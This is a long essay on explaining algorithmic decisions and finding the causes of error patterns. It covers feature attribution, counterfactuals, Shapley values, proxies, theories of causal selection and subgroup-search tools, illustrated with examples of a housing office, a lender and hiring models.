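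Methods for explaining algorithms depend on such choices too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the methods that divide a score among its inputs and concludes that none is free of assumptions. The choice of reference point also matters in US credit law, which requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Official guidance suggests two ways to find these reasons, according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019). The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons, but both select from the factors the lender already scores.

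Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, describes what explanations of single decisions can leave out. Suppose an algorithm rejects Nora, a competent job applicant. She could ask which of her features caused the rejection, which were only correlated with it, what the designers had the algorithm optimise, what part the training data played, and which of her qualities the employer had quantified. Most explanation methods address only the questions about her features. If the employer finds staff turnover expensive and defines a good employee as one who stays a long time, an explanation might correctly list Nora's short spells in earlier jobs. But it would omit the choice to predict length of stay, because that choice is the same for every applicant.

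An explanation can also miss a factor just because of which cases it compares, as happened with the foreign code in the card example. If the housing office compared the woman only with other callers, the explanation would attribute the decision entirely to her income, because every caller has the same value, zero, for dependants.

### Causes further upstream

When something changes an input before it reaches the model, explanations usually attribute the decision to the input rather than to what changed it. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. Its inputs are the season, whether it is raining, whether a sprinkler is on and whether the pavement is wet. The season affects the rain and the sprinkler, which wet the pavement, but the model's formula uses only the sprinkler and the wetness. Attribution methods that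 ignore these connections give the season a score of zero, although a change of season would change the prediction.

The housing office's script corresponds to the season, and the false zero to the wet pavement. The zero explains what the program did. But Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that people may confuse why a system denied them credit with why they are not creditworthy. The woman could make the same mistake about her rent and wonder why she doesn't qualify when she does.

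An upstream cause is harder to notice when it changes several inputs at once. Suppose a lender's web form sometimes fails to save its second page, leaving three fields blank, and each blank field lowers an applicant's score by 10 points. If her short credit history lowers her score by 15, the credit history will top the list of reasons, even though the lost page lowered her score by 30. Barocas and colleagues describe a related problem with advice to applicants. A lender that tells someone to earn more assumes that nothing else will change, but a person who moves to a better-paid job also resets their length of employment to zero, and may be refused again.

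### Proxies

A proxy is an input that carries information about something else, such as a protected characteristic. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) study proxies using a strict kind of single-decision explanation. Each explanation is a set of the applicant's characteristics that guarantees the decision whatever the rest of the application contains, and that would no longer guarantee it if any characteristic were removed.

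One example uses a simplified version of a German credit dataset. A model rates Yahya, a man, as a good risk. The explanation consists of his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his being single and his wish to buy a car. It doesn't include his gender. But no woman in this dataset is both single and borrowing for a car, so the explanation applies only to men. Someone would need the other applicants' records, not just Yahya's application, to discover this.

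Sonna and Grastien also prove that the usual test for bias in a single decision can give different results for two processes that make the same decision about every real person. The test changes the applicant's gender on the record and checks whether the decision changes. A process that passes this test for everybody can be altered to decide differently for one imaginary applicant, a woman who matches Yahya in everything but gender. The altered process fails the test because changing Yahya's gender on the record now changes the decision. But the dataset contains no such woman, so both processes make the same decision about everyone in it.

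This proof assumes that cases missing from the data can't occur. But single women do buy cars, and if one applies, the processes may disagree about a real applicant. A proxy also doesn't always lead to unfair treatment. Sonna and Grastien constructed a matching profile for women, with the same age, savings and loan length but a different marital status, and the model rated it as a good risk too.

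Attribution scores have a similar difficulty with proxies. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that SHAP can divide credit between a protected characteristic and its proxies based on how they are correlated rather than what each causes, which can hide discrimination.

### Several sufficient causes

Suppose a lender rejects anyone whose income is below a minimum or whose address fails an automatic check. The lender's app cuts off flat numbers, so the check fails for everyone who lives in a flat. A man who lives in a flat and earns less than the minimum applies through the app, and the lender rejects him.

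If an applicant is rejected because his income is too low and he fails the address check, a counterfactual explanation that changes one thing at a time can't identify a cause, because correcting either problem leaves the other. A Shapley value calculation counts a rejection as 1 and an approval as 0, starts from an applicant with neither problem, and adds the problems in each possible order.

| Order | Credit to A (income) | Credit to B (address) |
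|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

When either of two problems is enough for a rejection, whichever comes first causes it and the second adds nothing. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg use this rule to show why it is necessary to average over both orders. A method that only removed one problem at a time would assign zero to both, because the remaining problem would still cause the rejection.

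The man can tell from the two values of ½ that the address mattered, but not what to do about it. If the lender rejected only people with both problems, the first problem added would change nothing and the second would cause the rejection, so each would again average ½. He could then get the loan by fixing either problem, whereas under the real rule he has to fix both. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) explains that a Shapley value measures how much an input adds, on average, towards guaranteeing the output, and recommends reporting necessary and sufficient factors directly.

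*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) proposes a way to measure how necessary and how sufficient an input is for an output. To test necessity, an analyst varies only that input and sees how often the output changes. To test sufficiency, the analyst holds the input fixed and varies everything else. If a man's low income and failed address check are each sufficient for a rejection, neither is necessary, and only a change to both would help him. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that for some decisions there is no part of a person's record, however large, whose change would guarantee a different result.

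Comparing the app with the website makes the app's fault easy to find. If 30% of applicants who live in flats have incomes below the minimum, the lender rejects 30% of those who apply on the website and all of those who apply through the app. Repairing the app would prevent 70% of these app rejections, but not this man's, because his income is also too low. If the lender tells him only about his income, he may find a better-paid job, apply through the app again and be rejected again.

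### Causes in society

Some causes lie so far outside the model that technical staff may not consider them part of the explanation. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue for "socio-structural" explanations, which attribute a model's outputs partly to the institutions, norms and economic conditions around it.

In an example invented by Smart and Kasirzadeh, a technology company uses a model that keeps recommending men for senior posts. SHAP explanations for one man and one woman show that his ten years of leadership experience add 0.4 to his score, while her seven years add 0.2 to hers. The explanations for other women look similar. Auditors then find that the company trained the model on its own hiring from 2000 to 2020, when 85% of its executives were men, and that the model deducts 0.1 for each year of a career gap longer than six months. Of the female candidates,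 40% had gaps, averaging 2.5 years, while 10% of the men had gaps, averaging one year. If all of these gaps were long enough to count, the average deduction would be 0.1 points for women and 0.01 for men. Smart and Kasirzadeh trace the difference to the expectation that women will do most of the childcare.

A good attribution could explain part of this by showing that the career gap lowered a particular woman's score by 0.25 points. It could not show that women have more gaps, or why. The company's past hiring would not appear either, because it is the same for every candidate. The auditors' other finding, that the model ignores where candidates live, is less convincing. Long commutes may well limit mothers' choice of jobs, but where mothers live can lower their scores only through an input the model uses, such as years of experience, and the example doesn't establish that it does.

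Smart and Kasirzadeh accept that socio-structural explanations are not always useful. Lauren Ross's *What is social structural explanation?* (2023) offers a way to tell when they are. In her example, Jason, a poor factory worker, loses his job because the city cancels the only bus that would get him to work in time for his 6 a.m. shift. Haslanger explains such outcomes by a person's place in a larger whole. Ross objects that Jason is also part of a family and a church, which have nothing to do with why he lost his job. In her view, the bus network matters because it limits his choices. If the bus had been running and he had decided not to take it, his own choice would explain the outcome.

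The same test works for the hiring model. If the company stopped deducting points for career gaps, the average difference between women's and men's scores should shrink by 0.09. Any remaining difference would need another explanation.

### Adding the channel to the inputs

One objection is that explanations just need more inputs. If the housing office added how applicants contacted it to the list of inputs, the explanation of the woman's rejection could include that she telephoned.

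An explanation of a single decision reveals the cause if the program uses the application channel directly, for example by giving telephone applications a lower score. It also does so if it covers the office's whole process instead of only the program. Changing "telephone" to "website" in the woman's database record would not change the decision, because the program never reads that field. But if a clerk resubmitted her application on the website, the office would approve it, so the explanation "you would have qualified if you had applied online" correctly identifies the fault.

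Feature attribution gives less clear results. In a simplified version of the office, every applicant has two children and earns £1,900 a month, and half of them telephone. The office rejects all the callers and nobody else, so the rejection rate is 0.5. One caller's rejection counts as 1, and feature attribution divides the difference of 0.5 between the channel and the recorded number of dependants.

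| How the method treats the inputs | Credit to channel | Credit to recorded dependants |
|---|---|---|
| Varies each input independently | 0 | 0.5 |
| Keeps correlated inputs together | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Puts earlier causes first | 0.5 | 0 |

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend varying the inputs independently in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, which here reflects what the program itself responds to. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) notes that Shapley values may fail to distinguish correlated inputs when a method keeps them together. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) lets an analyst who knows that one input determines another give the first all the credit.

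Wang, Wiens and Lundberg argue that the dispute is about where the model ends. An analyst who draws the boundary around the program credits the record, while one who draws it around the whole process credits the channel. They avoid the choice by crediting the links between causes instead of the causes. In this example, the link from the channel to the record and the link from the record to the decision would each get 0.5.

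An explanation that accounts for causal links between inputs seems the most informative, but someone has to specify those links. *shapr* (2025), a software package for calculating such explanations, requires users to specify at least a partial causal order and, for some methods, where confounding occurs. Mistakes can distort the explanation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) gives an example in which an analyst adds a link that has no effect, and the asymmetric method moves all of the credit to one input.

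So adding the channel to the list of inputs helps if somebody already suspects it and knows roughly how it could matter. The next fault may depend on which call centre answered or whether the clerk had installed an update, and no list will include every such factor.

### Adding up the explanations

Another objection is that a pattern is nothing more than its cases, so once an office has explained all 2,000 telephone decisions, it may seem to have nothing left to explain.

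The pattern consists of the decisions, but the explanations leave out much of what is true of each decision. If all 2,000 explanations give the channel zero credit, its total credit is also zero. In the card example, averaging the attributions helped because the country code was among the inputs and the analyst compared two sets of machines. The housing office could likewise add the channel to each record and compare the rates, but it would then be comparing the decisions without any help from the 2,000 explanations.

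The same problem can arise without software. If a teacher grades fifty students' exams under a quota of one A, someone could correctly explain each grade by how good the paper was compared with the others. But all fifty explanations together wouldn't explain why there was only one A. Comparing the class with one whose teacher set no quota would explain that.

Haslanger distinguishes a collection from a structured whole, in which the parts constrain one another. If someone throws a handful of dog treats down a hill, separate explanations of where each one lands leave little out. But a treat inside a ball goes wherever the ball goes, so the best explanation of where it ends up is about the ball. By this standard, separate explanations are enough for coincidences, such as a bakery's unlucky week of declined payments, but not for faults with a common source.

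Pooling all the data can hide a cause that is visible when groups are analyzed separately. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) presents a method that looks for causes of differences between groups and for the subpopulations in which those causes operate. The method produced five explanations for one dataset, and none of the causes had a statistically significant effect on the population as a whole.

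### From the group to one of its members

The most serious objection is that explanations of patterns can also mislead. Marmot reports that in a study of British civil servants, 95% of lung cancer deaths were among smokers. But age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from the disease, because most smokers do not die of it. Smoking accounts for most of the difference between the groups but is a poor guide to which smokers will die of lung cancer.

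It is also hard to infer the cause of one person's outcome from group results. In *The Probability of Causation*, Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) imagine a large trial in which 30% of people with headaches recover after taking aspirin and 12% recover without it. Ann took aspirin and recovered, and she wants to know whether the aspirin was the cause. Out of every 100 people like her, about 12 would have recovered without it. If all 12 are among the 30 who recover with aspirin, the aspirin cured the other 18, and the probability that it cured Ann is 60%. But aspirin might also keep some people from recovering. If it kept all 12 from recovering, it cured all 30 who recovered after taking it. The trial therefore shows only that the probability lies between 60% and 100%. A bigger trial wouldn't narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same headache both with and without aspirin.

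Evidence about the steps between a cause and its effect can help, but *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) finds that the improvement may be modest even under ideal conditions.

The lower limit in such cases is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio. For the housing office's callers with dependants, whose risk ratio was 8.5, the limit is about 88%. This is also the exact figure, because a false zero can only reduce someone's income limit and so never leads to an approval. The missing question caused 300 of the 340 wrong rejections in that group. The other 40 callers would have been rejected anyway for another reason.

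Unlike Ann's doctor, the office can check whether the script changed a particular caller's decision by entering the right number of dependants and running the program again. It would have to do this for each caller before telling her that the script was to blame, and the same is true of any system that staff can rerun on corrected data. The objection therefore limits what a pattern can show about one person, but it doesn't make explaining single decisions a way to find the fault.

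### Which causes a single explanation can reveal

In principle, an explanation of one decision can include any cause that affected it, however far back. An inspector with full access could trace the woman's rejection from the income limit to the false zero, then to the database's default, and finally to the script, without looking at any other caller's case. The inspector would only need a reason to doubt the zero, which the woman could provide.

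Feature attributions and counterfactuals usually don't trace causes back that far. They can reveal a cause if it is one of the inputs and its value differs in at least one of the alternatives. If a counterfactual changes only one input at a time, there must also be no other cause sufficient to produce the same output. The country code on the rail ticket meets these conditions, but the ticket machine's factory setting, the employer's decision to predict length of stay and the expectations about childcare do not.

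Even a complete explanation of one decision can leave out a cause of the wider pattern, because that cause may not have affected that decision. Suppose an office fails to ask callers about dependants. If it rejects a caller without children because a clerk mistyped her income, the missing question did not affect her result. One decision also cannot show how common a fault is.

Comparing cases helps find a fault only if the fault affected some cases and not others. The bank's mistaken threshold affected every customer, so comparing customers would not have revealed it. Similarly, if the housing office had taken every application by telephone with the same script, tracing one parent's rejection back to the script would have been a better way to find the fault than comparing applications.

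## Which factors an explanation should highlight

An inspector who traces a rejected application back finds far more causes than would fit in a letter. The housing office would not have turned down the caller with two children if the telephone line had failed, if the clerk had been ill, or if the council had never offered help with rent. Bebb and Beebee's *Causal selection and egalitarianism* gives the example of an email that depended on electricity reaching the laptop as well as on its author pressing "send". The paper describes an "egalitarian" view of causation, on which everything an effect depends on is equally one of its causes. John Stuart Mill likewise thought the real cause was the whole set of conditions, and that nobody had any right, philosophically speaking, to call just one of them the cause.

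In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications and concluded that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause. They pick one or two causes from many, and a statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy them unless it comes with a cause. Whoever writes an explanation therefore has to choose which causes to include. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several criteria for this choice, and these do not always favour the same factor.

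### Factors that make a difference

Woodward's criterion is the least demanding, requiring only that the factor make a difference to the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he also holds that a good explanation lets people work out how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. In a standard example, a man takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. The pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

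This criterion excludes irrelevant factors but admits many useless ones. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that the numerical settings inside a model can explain its behaviour and still be the wrong kind of explanation for most people who deal with it. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, gives the example of a job applicant who learns that her application activated one numbered node in a network and inhibited another. Even if true, this explanation would not help her, and neither would the explanation that she received a rejection letter because she applied.

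Franklin-Hall (2016) raises a related objection to Woodward's account in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*. Finer detail always answers more questions about what would have happened otherwise, so the account seems to favour the node numbers over any explanation in ordinary terms. Making a difference is therefore only a minimum condition, and an explainer needs other criteria to choose among the factors that meet it.

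### Links that hold in many circumstances

Vaassen proposes that explanations should highlight robust links between input and output. He imagines GOV-1, an algorithm that uses a questionnaire to select candidates for all government jobs and does so better than any human team. Applicants don't know how it weighs their answers, so they can't tell whether to work for higher grades or join an international exchange. He argues that they need to know which links hold across the circumstances in which people will use the algorithm. Having no numerals in one's Twitter handle might raise the chance of a job by 0.02%, but only for a white woman with a law degree from a foreign university. That link is too fragile to be worth knowing. A university degree might be essential for everyone except people who have an IQ above 150 and firmly reject conspiracy theories, so anyone planning to apply should know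 about that link.

Woodward calls a similar property invariance. Smoking causes lung cancer across different diets and environments, whereas a spring obeys Hooke's law only until someone stretches it too far. Looking for robust links can also reveal causes that nobody intended. If unconscious bias leads a hiring committee to mark down candidates with foreign-sounding names, the link between name and result may be very robust, but an explanation based on the members' own reasons would omit it.

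The Twitter handle is an easy case because its effect is tiny and confined to a small group. Suppose instead that a numeral in the handle guaranteed rejection for the same women. The link would hold in just as few circumstances, but a woman in that group would want to know about it more than anything else about GOV-1. Robustness is therefore a poor guide to what to tell her, though it is a good guide to what to tell the public about the algorithm.

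*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) uses "robust" differently, to describe an explanation that different explanation methods produce in comparable contexts. If several methods agreed about the Twitter handle, the explanation would be more credible, but the link would be just as fragile.

### Neither too specific nor too general

The philosopher Stephen Yablo requires a cause to be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include what the effect needed and nothing more. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The proportional cause is that the triangle was red. Scarlet is too specific, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too, and coloured is too general, because it would have ignored blue.

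The same reasoning favours smoking over any single chemical as the explanation of lung cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each carcinogen in smoke makes a difference to only a small subset of cases, while smoking makes a difference to most. People who want to prevent the disease therefore try to get smokers to quit.

Proportionality fails when someone describes a cause only by its effect. "Your record met the conditions for rejection" is true of exactly the applicants an office rejects, so it is neither too specific nor too general, but they learn nothing from it. Franklin-Hall argues that Woodward's account either does not rank general explanations above detailed ones or puts so much weight on generality that it supports some that are "virtually vacuous".

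The philosopher Michael Strevens proposes combining causes in one explanation only if they are physically alike. A rock and a sonic boom can both break a window, but on his view they need separate explanations. An office could use a more practical rule and group only the errors that a single repair would prevent. "Your record was wrong" covers both a mistyped income and a false number of dependants, but the rule would separate them because a better telephone script might prevent the second error and not the first.

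### Departures from a norm

Psychologists have studied how people select causes in everyday life. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) describes an experiment about a receptionist's pens, which administrative assistants are allowed to take but professors are not. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. She would have had a pen if either of them had left theirs, but participants tended to agree that the professor caused the problem (an average of 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7) and to disagree that the assistant did (2.8).

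Participants might simply have been blaming the professor, so Hitchcock and Knobe also tested a case with nobody to blame. In it, a machine short-circuits if a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time, and only the black one is supposed to touch it. More than 3,400 people rated the red wire at 4.9 as the cause and the black wire at 2.7, and the philosophers among them showed a similar gap.

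Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because the abnormal factor is usually the best one to change. Suppose a reviewer rejects a paper for using the word "and" more than three times a page. The author could avoid the word in future, but hardly any other reviewer has such a rule, so finding a different reviewer makes more sense. Restoring what is normal also tends to create fewer new problems. If a factory worker forgets to oil a machine, a colleague could do it instead, but that might take the colleague away from another task.

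The habit can also hide a fault. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, reports that people favour the abnormal cause when an outcome needs both of two factors, but the normal one when either would have been enough. He discusses a formula from Icard and colleagues that fits both findings. The strength of a cause C is

P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency,

where necessity is the probability that removing C would prevent the outcome, and sufficiency is the probability that introducing C would produce it.

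To simplify the housing example, suppose the office wrongly rejects everyone who telephones and has dependants, and nobody else. One applicant in five telephones, and two in five have dependants, both among those who telephone and among those who don't.

| Factor | Necessity | Sufficiency | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephoning | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 |
| Having dependants | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 |

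If people judge as the formula predicts, they will name the telephone call rather than the children, which points them towards the fault. But the man whose flat number was cut off by the lender's app also earned too little. Either problem was enough for the lender to reject him, so each has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, and its strength equals the share of applicants who have it. If 30% of applicants earn too little and 5% fail the address check, people will name his income and won't look at the app.

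What counts as abnormal also depends on who is judging. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which opponents and supporters of abortion rights made different causal judgments about acts intended to end a pregnancy. A housing manager who thinks everyone should apply online may see the woman's telephone call as the abnormal factor. A manager who thinks callers should hear the same questions as everyone else will pick the script.

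### What people need to do with an explanation

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) consider an explanation good to the extent that it enables its audience to draw the inferences a particular purpose requires. For example, someone may understand a fridge well enough to keep food fresh but not well enough to repair it. The same fact can also have several true explanations. A cheetah runs fast because of its muscles, because it hunts fast prey, and because of how its ancestors evolved. Which explanation is best depends on who is asking and why.

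The definition can be applied to a model that a Beijing hospital used to predict whether patients with brain injuries would regain consciousness. The model adds up only nine factors, and neuroscientists recognise all of them. This information is a good explanation for researchers, who can easily compare the model with earlier findings. A doctor deciding whether to use the model at another hospital needs to know more, because she has to judge whether the same links hold for different patients. Activity in one of the brain networks that the model relies on also varies with depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty, and nobody yet knows enough about these effects to be sure that the links will hold.

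Zednik links what people need from an explanation to their roles. Operators, such as bank tellers who enter data and receive a risk score, mostly need to know what the system does with its inputs. A teller has to know that a date of birth starts with the year, because entering it in another order makes the score meaningless. Decision subjects, such as loan applicants, mostly need to know why they got a result, in terms of their own circumstances rather than variables and codes.

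This works well for the date of birth. If a score looks too high, showing the teller the inputs that contributed most to it would lead them to a badly formatted date sooner than to a misspelt surname. It works less well when only the applicant can recognise the error. The caller with two children could tell something was wrong from the entry "dependants: 0", which shows how the database represented her family. She needed some of the information that Zednik's division would give mainly to the clerk.

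### How the access channel fares

The access channel has an unusual combination of properties. It usually has no bearing on the merits of a case, since a family that applies by telephone needs help with rent just as much as one that fills in a form. A bank that screens for fraud may have better reasons to consider it. An applicant can change the channel by switching to the website, and the office can change it by rewriting the script. The channel may also matter only in combination with another factor, such as having dependants.

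An explainer who looks for departures from a norm has good reason to mention telephoning, because the channel shouldn't affect the result. One who looks for robust links may leave it out, because telephoning made no difference to the 60% of callers without dependants and will make no difference to anyone once the office corrects the script. The Twitter handle in Vaassen's example is also an irrelevant detail that matters only for a certain kind of applicant. But it changed the chance of success by 0.02%, whereas telephoning raised the risk of a wrong rejection by 37.5 percentage points for callers with dependants.

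Proportionality helps in choosing how specific the wording should be. "Because you telephoned" is too general, since callers without dependants had no extra trouble. "Because you spoke to Daniel on Tuesday" is too specific, since any other clerk would have read out the same questions. "Because you telephoned and have dependants" is about right, and also more robust, because it holds whichever clerk answers and whatever the caller's age.

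### When the criteria disagree

Sometimes the most robust factor is one that nobody can change. Suppose a car insurer charges young drivers more whatever they drive and wherever they live, and gives a discount for a tracking device only to drivers of small cars. Age is more robustly linked to the price, but a 19-year-old who plans to buy a small car can choose to get the device. Vaassen's argument supports telling her about both, because he values causal knowledge for predicting outcomes as well as for influencing them. Learning that her age raises the price might persuade her to put off buying a car. Like Wachter and colleagues, he would also offer people several options, since one mortgage applicant may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another area.

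People's needs can also conflict when everyone is dealing with the same fault. At the housing office, four people might need four different explanations.

| Person | Task | Most useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Get the help she qualifies for | The office would approve the same application online |
| Clerk | Record applicants correctly | The script leaves out dependants |
| Software engineer | Remove the fault | The field defaults to zero when nobody fills it in |
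| Manager | Find the people affected | The fault affects callers with dependants |

Schuster and Boge suggest that people who debug a model need a more detailed explanation than people who are deciding whether to trust one of its predictions. That is true here, but the caller and the engineer also need different information. The caller needs to know that the website works properly, which she would not learn from an account of the default value, however simple. An engineer who knew only that the website works would still have to find the default.

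Giving each person only what they need can allow an error to continue. If the office just advises callers to apply online, those who can will do so, and complaints will probably fall. The office may then never correct the script, and people who can't use the website will keep receiving wrong rejections. Like avoiding the word "and" to please an eccentric reviewer, following the advice means working around the abnormal factor instead of removing it. Printing the recorded household on every letter would reduce this risk.

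### Whether anything could count as an explanation

Nyrup and Robinson consider the objection that if the quality of an explanation depends on its purpose, any explanation can be justified by choosing a convenient purpose. They accept part of this objection. They imagine relatives who ask why an AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma. If the relatives believed in astrology, and the only purpose were to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not, the position of the stars would count as a good explanation.

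Nyrup and Robinson reply that this doesn't make explanation arbitrary. Once the audience and purpose are specified, whether the information helps that audience draw the inferences it needs is an objective question. Similarly, a man of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, but his height is not a matter of opinion. The relatives would almost certainly want their story to be at least partly true, and astrology can't help with that. If a doctor insisted that a coherent story was enough, critics could object to that purpose, because giving families only a comforting story is paternalistic and may be manipulative. Nyrup and Robinson think this is a better criticism than claiming that astrology could never explain anything to anyone.

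The reply answers the charge that anything goes, but it leaves open who decides on the purpose. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, and want people to argue about purposes openly. If the housing office claimed that its letters exist to help applicants accept its decisions, its letter about the income limit would be a good explanation. Requiring every explanation to cite a difference-maker would rule out the stars, since the system's prediction doesn't depend on them, but not the letter, since a lower income would have led to an approval. To object to the letter, the caller has to argue that an explanation should also help her find out whether the decision was wrong.

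## Methods for finding the factor behind a pattern

The housing auditor compared the telephone line with the website because she already suspected that the channel mattered. A real system may record hundreds of details about each use, and nobody can think of every combination in advance, so analysts use programs to look for possible factors. Some programs search for groups with unusually many errors. Others combine explanations of single decisions, try to identify causal relationships, or describe in words how two sets of texts differ. All of them can suggest a factor, but analysts usually have to change that factor to find out whether it explains the pattern.

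### Searching for groups with many errors

Subgroup search needs a table with a row for each use of the system, a column for each attribute, and a label marking each output as good or bad. *MacroBase* (Bailis, Gan and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that can search up to 2 million records a second.

1. The program labels the most extreme 1% of records as bad, going by a measurement that the user has chosen, such as battery drain. Users can also supply their own labels.
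2. It counts how often each attribute value occurs among the bad records and discards values that occur in fewer than 0.1% of them.
3. It calculates a risk ratio for each remaining value, comparing the records that have it with all the others, and discards values with a ratio below 3.
4. It combines the surviving values into pairs and larger sets and applies the same two tests to these.
5. It ranks whatever is left and shows the list to the user.

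The program needs the risk ratio because anything common will turn up often among the failures. In an example from Bailis and colleagues, the iPhone 6 accounts for 500 of the 890 bad records, but also for 80,191 of the 90,922 good ones. Its risk ratio is about 0.18, which means that records from the iPhone 6 are bad less than a fifth as often as records from other phones.

Subgroup search can find faults that barely affect the overall error rate. Cambridge Mobile Telematics, which monitors driving through phones and sensors, had trouble noticing such faults. For example, a test version of Apple's iOS 9.0 stopped phones from connecting to the company's sensors, but so few customers had installed it that the overall failure rate stayed low. When the company used MacroBase, it found several faults it hadn't known about, including a battery problem on a particular device.

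Suppose the housing auditor ran such a search on her 10,000 applications, using her interviews to label the wrong rejections and fill in the real household sizes.

| Condition | Wrong rejections | Rate among all other applicants | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephoned | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 5% | 4 |
| Has dependants | 500 of 4,000 (12.5%) | 5% | 2.5 |
| Both | 340 of 800 (42.5%) | 5% | 8.5 |

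The combination has by far the highest ratio, but MacroBase would miss it with the default settings. Having dependants scores only 2.5, so the program would discard it before forming any pairs and report only the telephone. Bailis and colleagues test single values first because this takes little computation, and because one or two attributes are typically enough to explain an important fault. The auditor could lower the threshold to 2 to find the pair, but on a table with more columns she would also get many more meaningless results.

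She also depends on accurate labels. The office's records show who was rejected, but not who was rejected wrongly. Many ordinary applicants don't qualify, so a search that treated every rejection as wrong would mostly find that the office rejects people with high incomes.

The results also depend on which measurements are chosen. Bailis and colleagues tested MacroBase on groups of eleven database servers, one of which had a problem. For eight of the nine kinds of problem, the program ranked the faulty server first 93.8% of the time. It did much worse on the ninth, a badly written query, which affected different measurements from the ones the researchers had chosen. When they chose measurements to suit each kind of problem, the program always ranked the faulty server in the top three.

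A more recent method, AFISP, starts from the worst results instead of trying every combination. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) applied it to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They chose 91 features to describe 60,998 hospital stays. AFISP finds the tenth of patients for whom the model does worst, given their features, and learns short rules that describe them, such as "has sepsis and anaemia". It keeps a rule only if the model does clearly worse on the patients who fit it.

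The researchers scored the model by how often it gave a higher risk to a patient who deteriorated than to one who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.986 overall, but 0.81 for the 562 patients who had both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. AFISP reported thirteen such groups, nine of which could be described only by combining features. An exhaustive search of 34,716 combinations flagged 748 groups, including all thirteen, which someone would then have had to review.

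Subbaswamy and colleagues also tested whether the gap came from a shortage of examples. They retrained the model with more examples of patients who had anaemia and lung disease, and its results for that group improved. The shortage therefore explained at least part of the gap.

The 91 features didn't have to be inputs to the model. They included hospital size, the season and where the patient came from. Two of the thirteen groups consisted of patients transferred from nursing facilities. An analyst could also add an access channel to the list, even if the model doesn't use it.

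Photographs and free text have no columns to search, so a person or a program must first propose what the errors have in common. *GH-ESD* (2025) generates possible descriptions of the images on which a model fails, scores how well each image region fits a description, and checks whether errors become more frequent as the fit improves. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) instead asks a person whether selected cases belong to a suspected group, and uses the answers to refine the group. Researchers can check these methods on errors whose groups they already know. One measure in *CB-SLICE* (2026) is how many of the ten images that best fit a discovered group belong to a known group.

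Tables also express the order of events poorly. An online shop might crash only when a customer adds the same product to the basket twice and then removes it. *Automata Models for Effective Bug Pattern Description* (Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to present a method that runs many sequences of actions through the shop and looks for a small diagram of steps that matches every failing sequence and no passing one. The diagram can leave out the login because every test begins with one. The method works only on a system that the analyst can run repeatedly, and somebody must first list the actions to try.

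Companies have begun using AI agents to help trace faults in large online services. At the Chinese video company Kuaishou, according to *KRCA* (2026), such a system identified both the faulty service and the type of failure in 82% of incidents. The average time to locate a cause fell from 52 minutes to 11.8 minutes. The two averages come from different periods and different failures, so the system may not account for the whole drop.

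### Combining explanations of single decisions

Another approach is to calculate feature attributions for many cases and then summarise them. The analyst needs a representative set of cases and at least the ability to run the model. The result is either a ranking of the features or groups of cases in which the model seems to use the features in the same way.

SHAP summaries usually rank inputs by the average size of their contributions, ignoring the signs, because positive and negative contributions can cancel out. In the card example, a foreign country code adds 27 points to one payment in ten and a domestic code subtracts 3 from each of the other nine, so the plain average is zero. Ignoring the signs gives 0.1 × 27 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.4 points for the country code. Night-time adds 8 points to one payment in five and daytime subtracts 2 from each of the rest, which gives 3.2 points for the hour.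 The bank can tell from this ranking that the country code generally matters more than the hour, but it learns nothing about the station unless the analyst summarises the station's payments separately.

Clustering can reveal groups that nobody thought to separate. Spectral relevance analysis, developed for image classifiers, makes a heat map for each picture that shows which areas contributed most to the classification. It then shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones. A person judges whether the highlighted areas in each group make sense. In the best-known case, most of the maps for pictures of horses highlighted the horse or its surroundings, but one group highlighted a corner because the classifier had learned to recognise horses partly by a photographer's tag that appeared there.

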